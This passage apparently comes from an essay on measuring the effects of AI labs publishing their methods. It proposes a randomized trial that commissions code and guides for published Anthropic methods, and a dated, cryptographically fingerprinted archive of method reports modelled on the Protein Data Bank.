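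A cheaper version would commission working code and a clear guide for a random half of the methods Anthropic has already published. Thompson and Hanley paid $100 for each Wikipedia article. Good code would cost much more, but still little by a laboratory's standards. The experiment would measure how much a clearer explanation helps academics and developers of open models, but not when OpenAI or Google would have found the methods.

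For future techniques, AI companies could create their own version of the Protein Data Bank. Each would write a dated report when a method first worked and give an outside body a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that doesn't reveal the text but can later prove it hasn't changed. After two years, the companies would publish all the reports, so that none could release only those that made it look early. No such archive exists for RLHF or Constitutional AI, so a study of them would depend on old company records and, where those are missing, former employees' memories.
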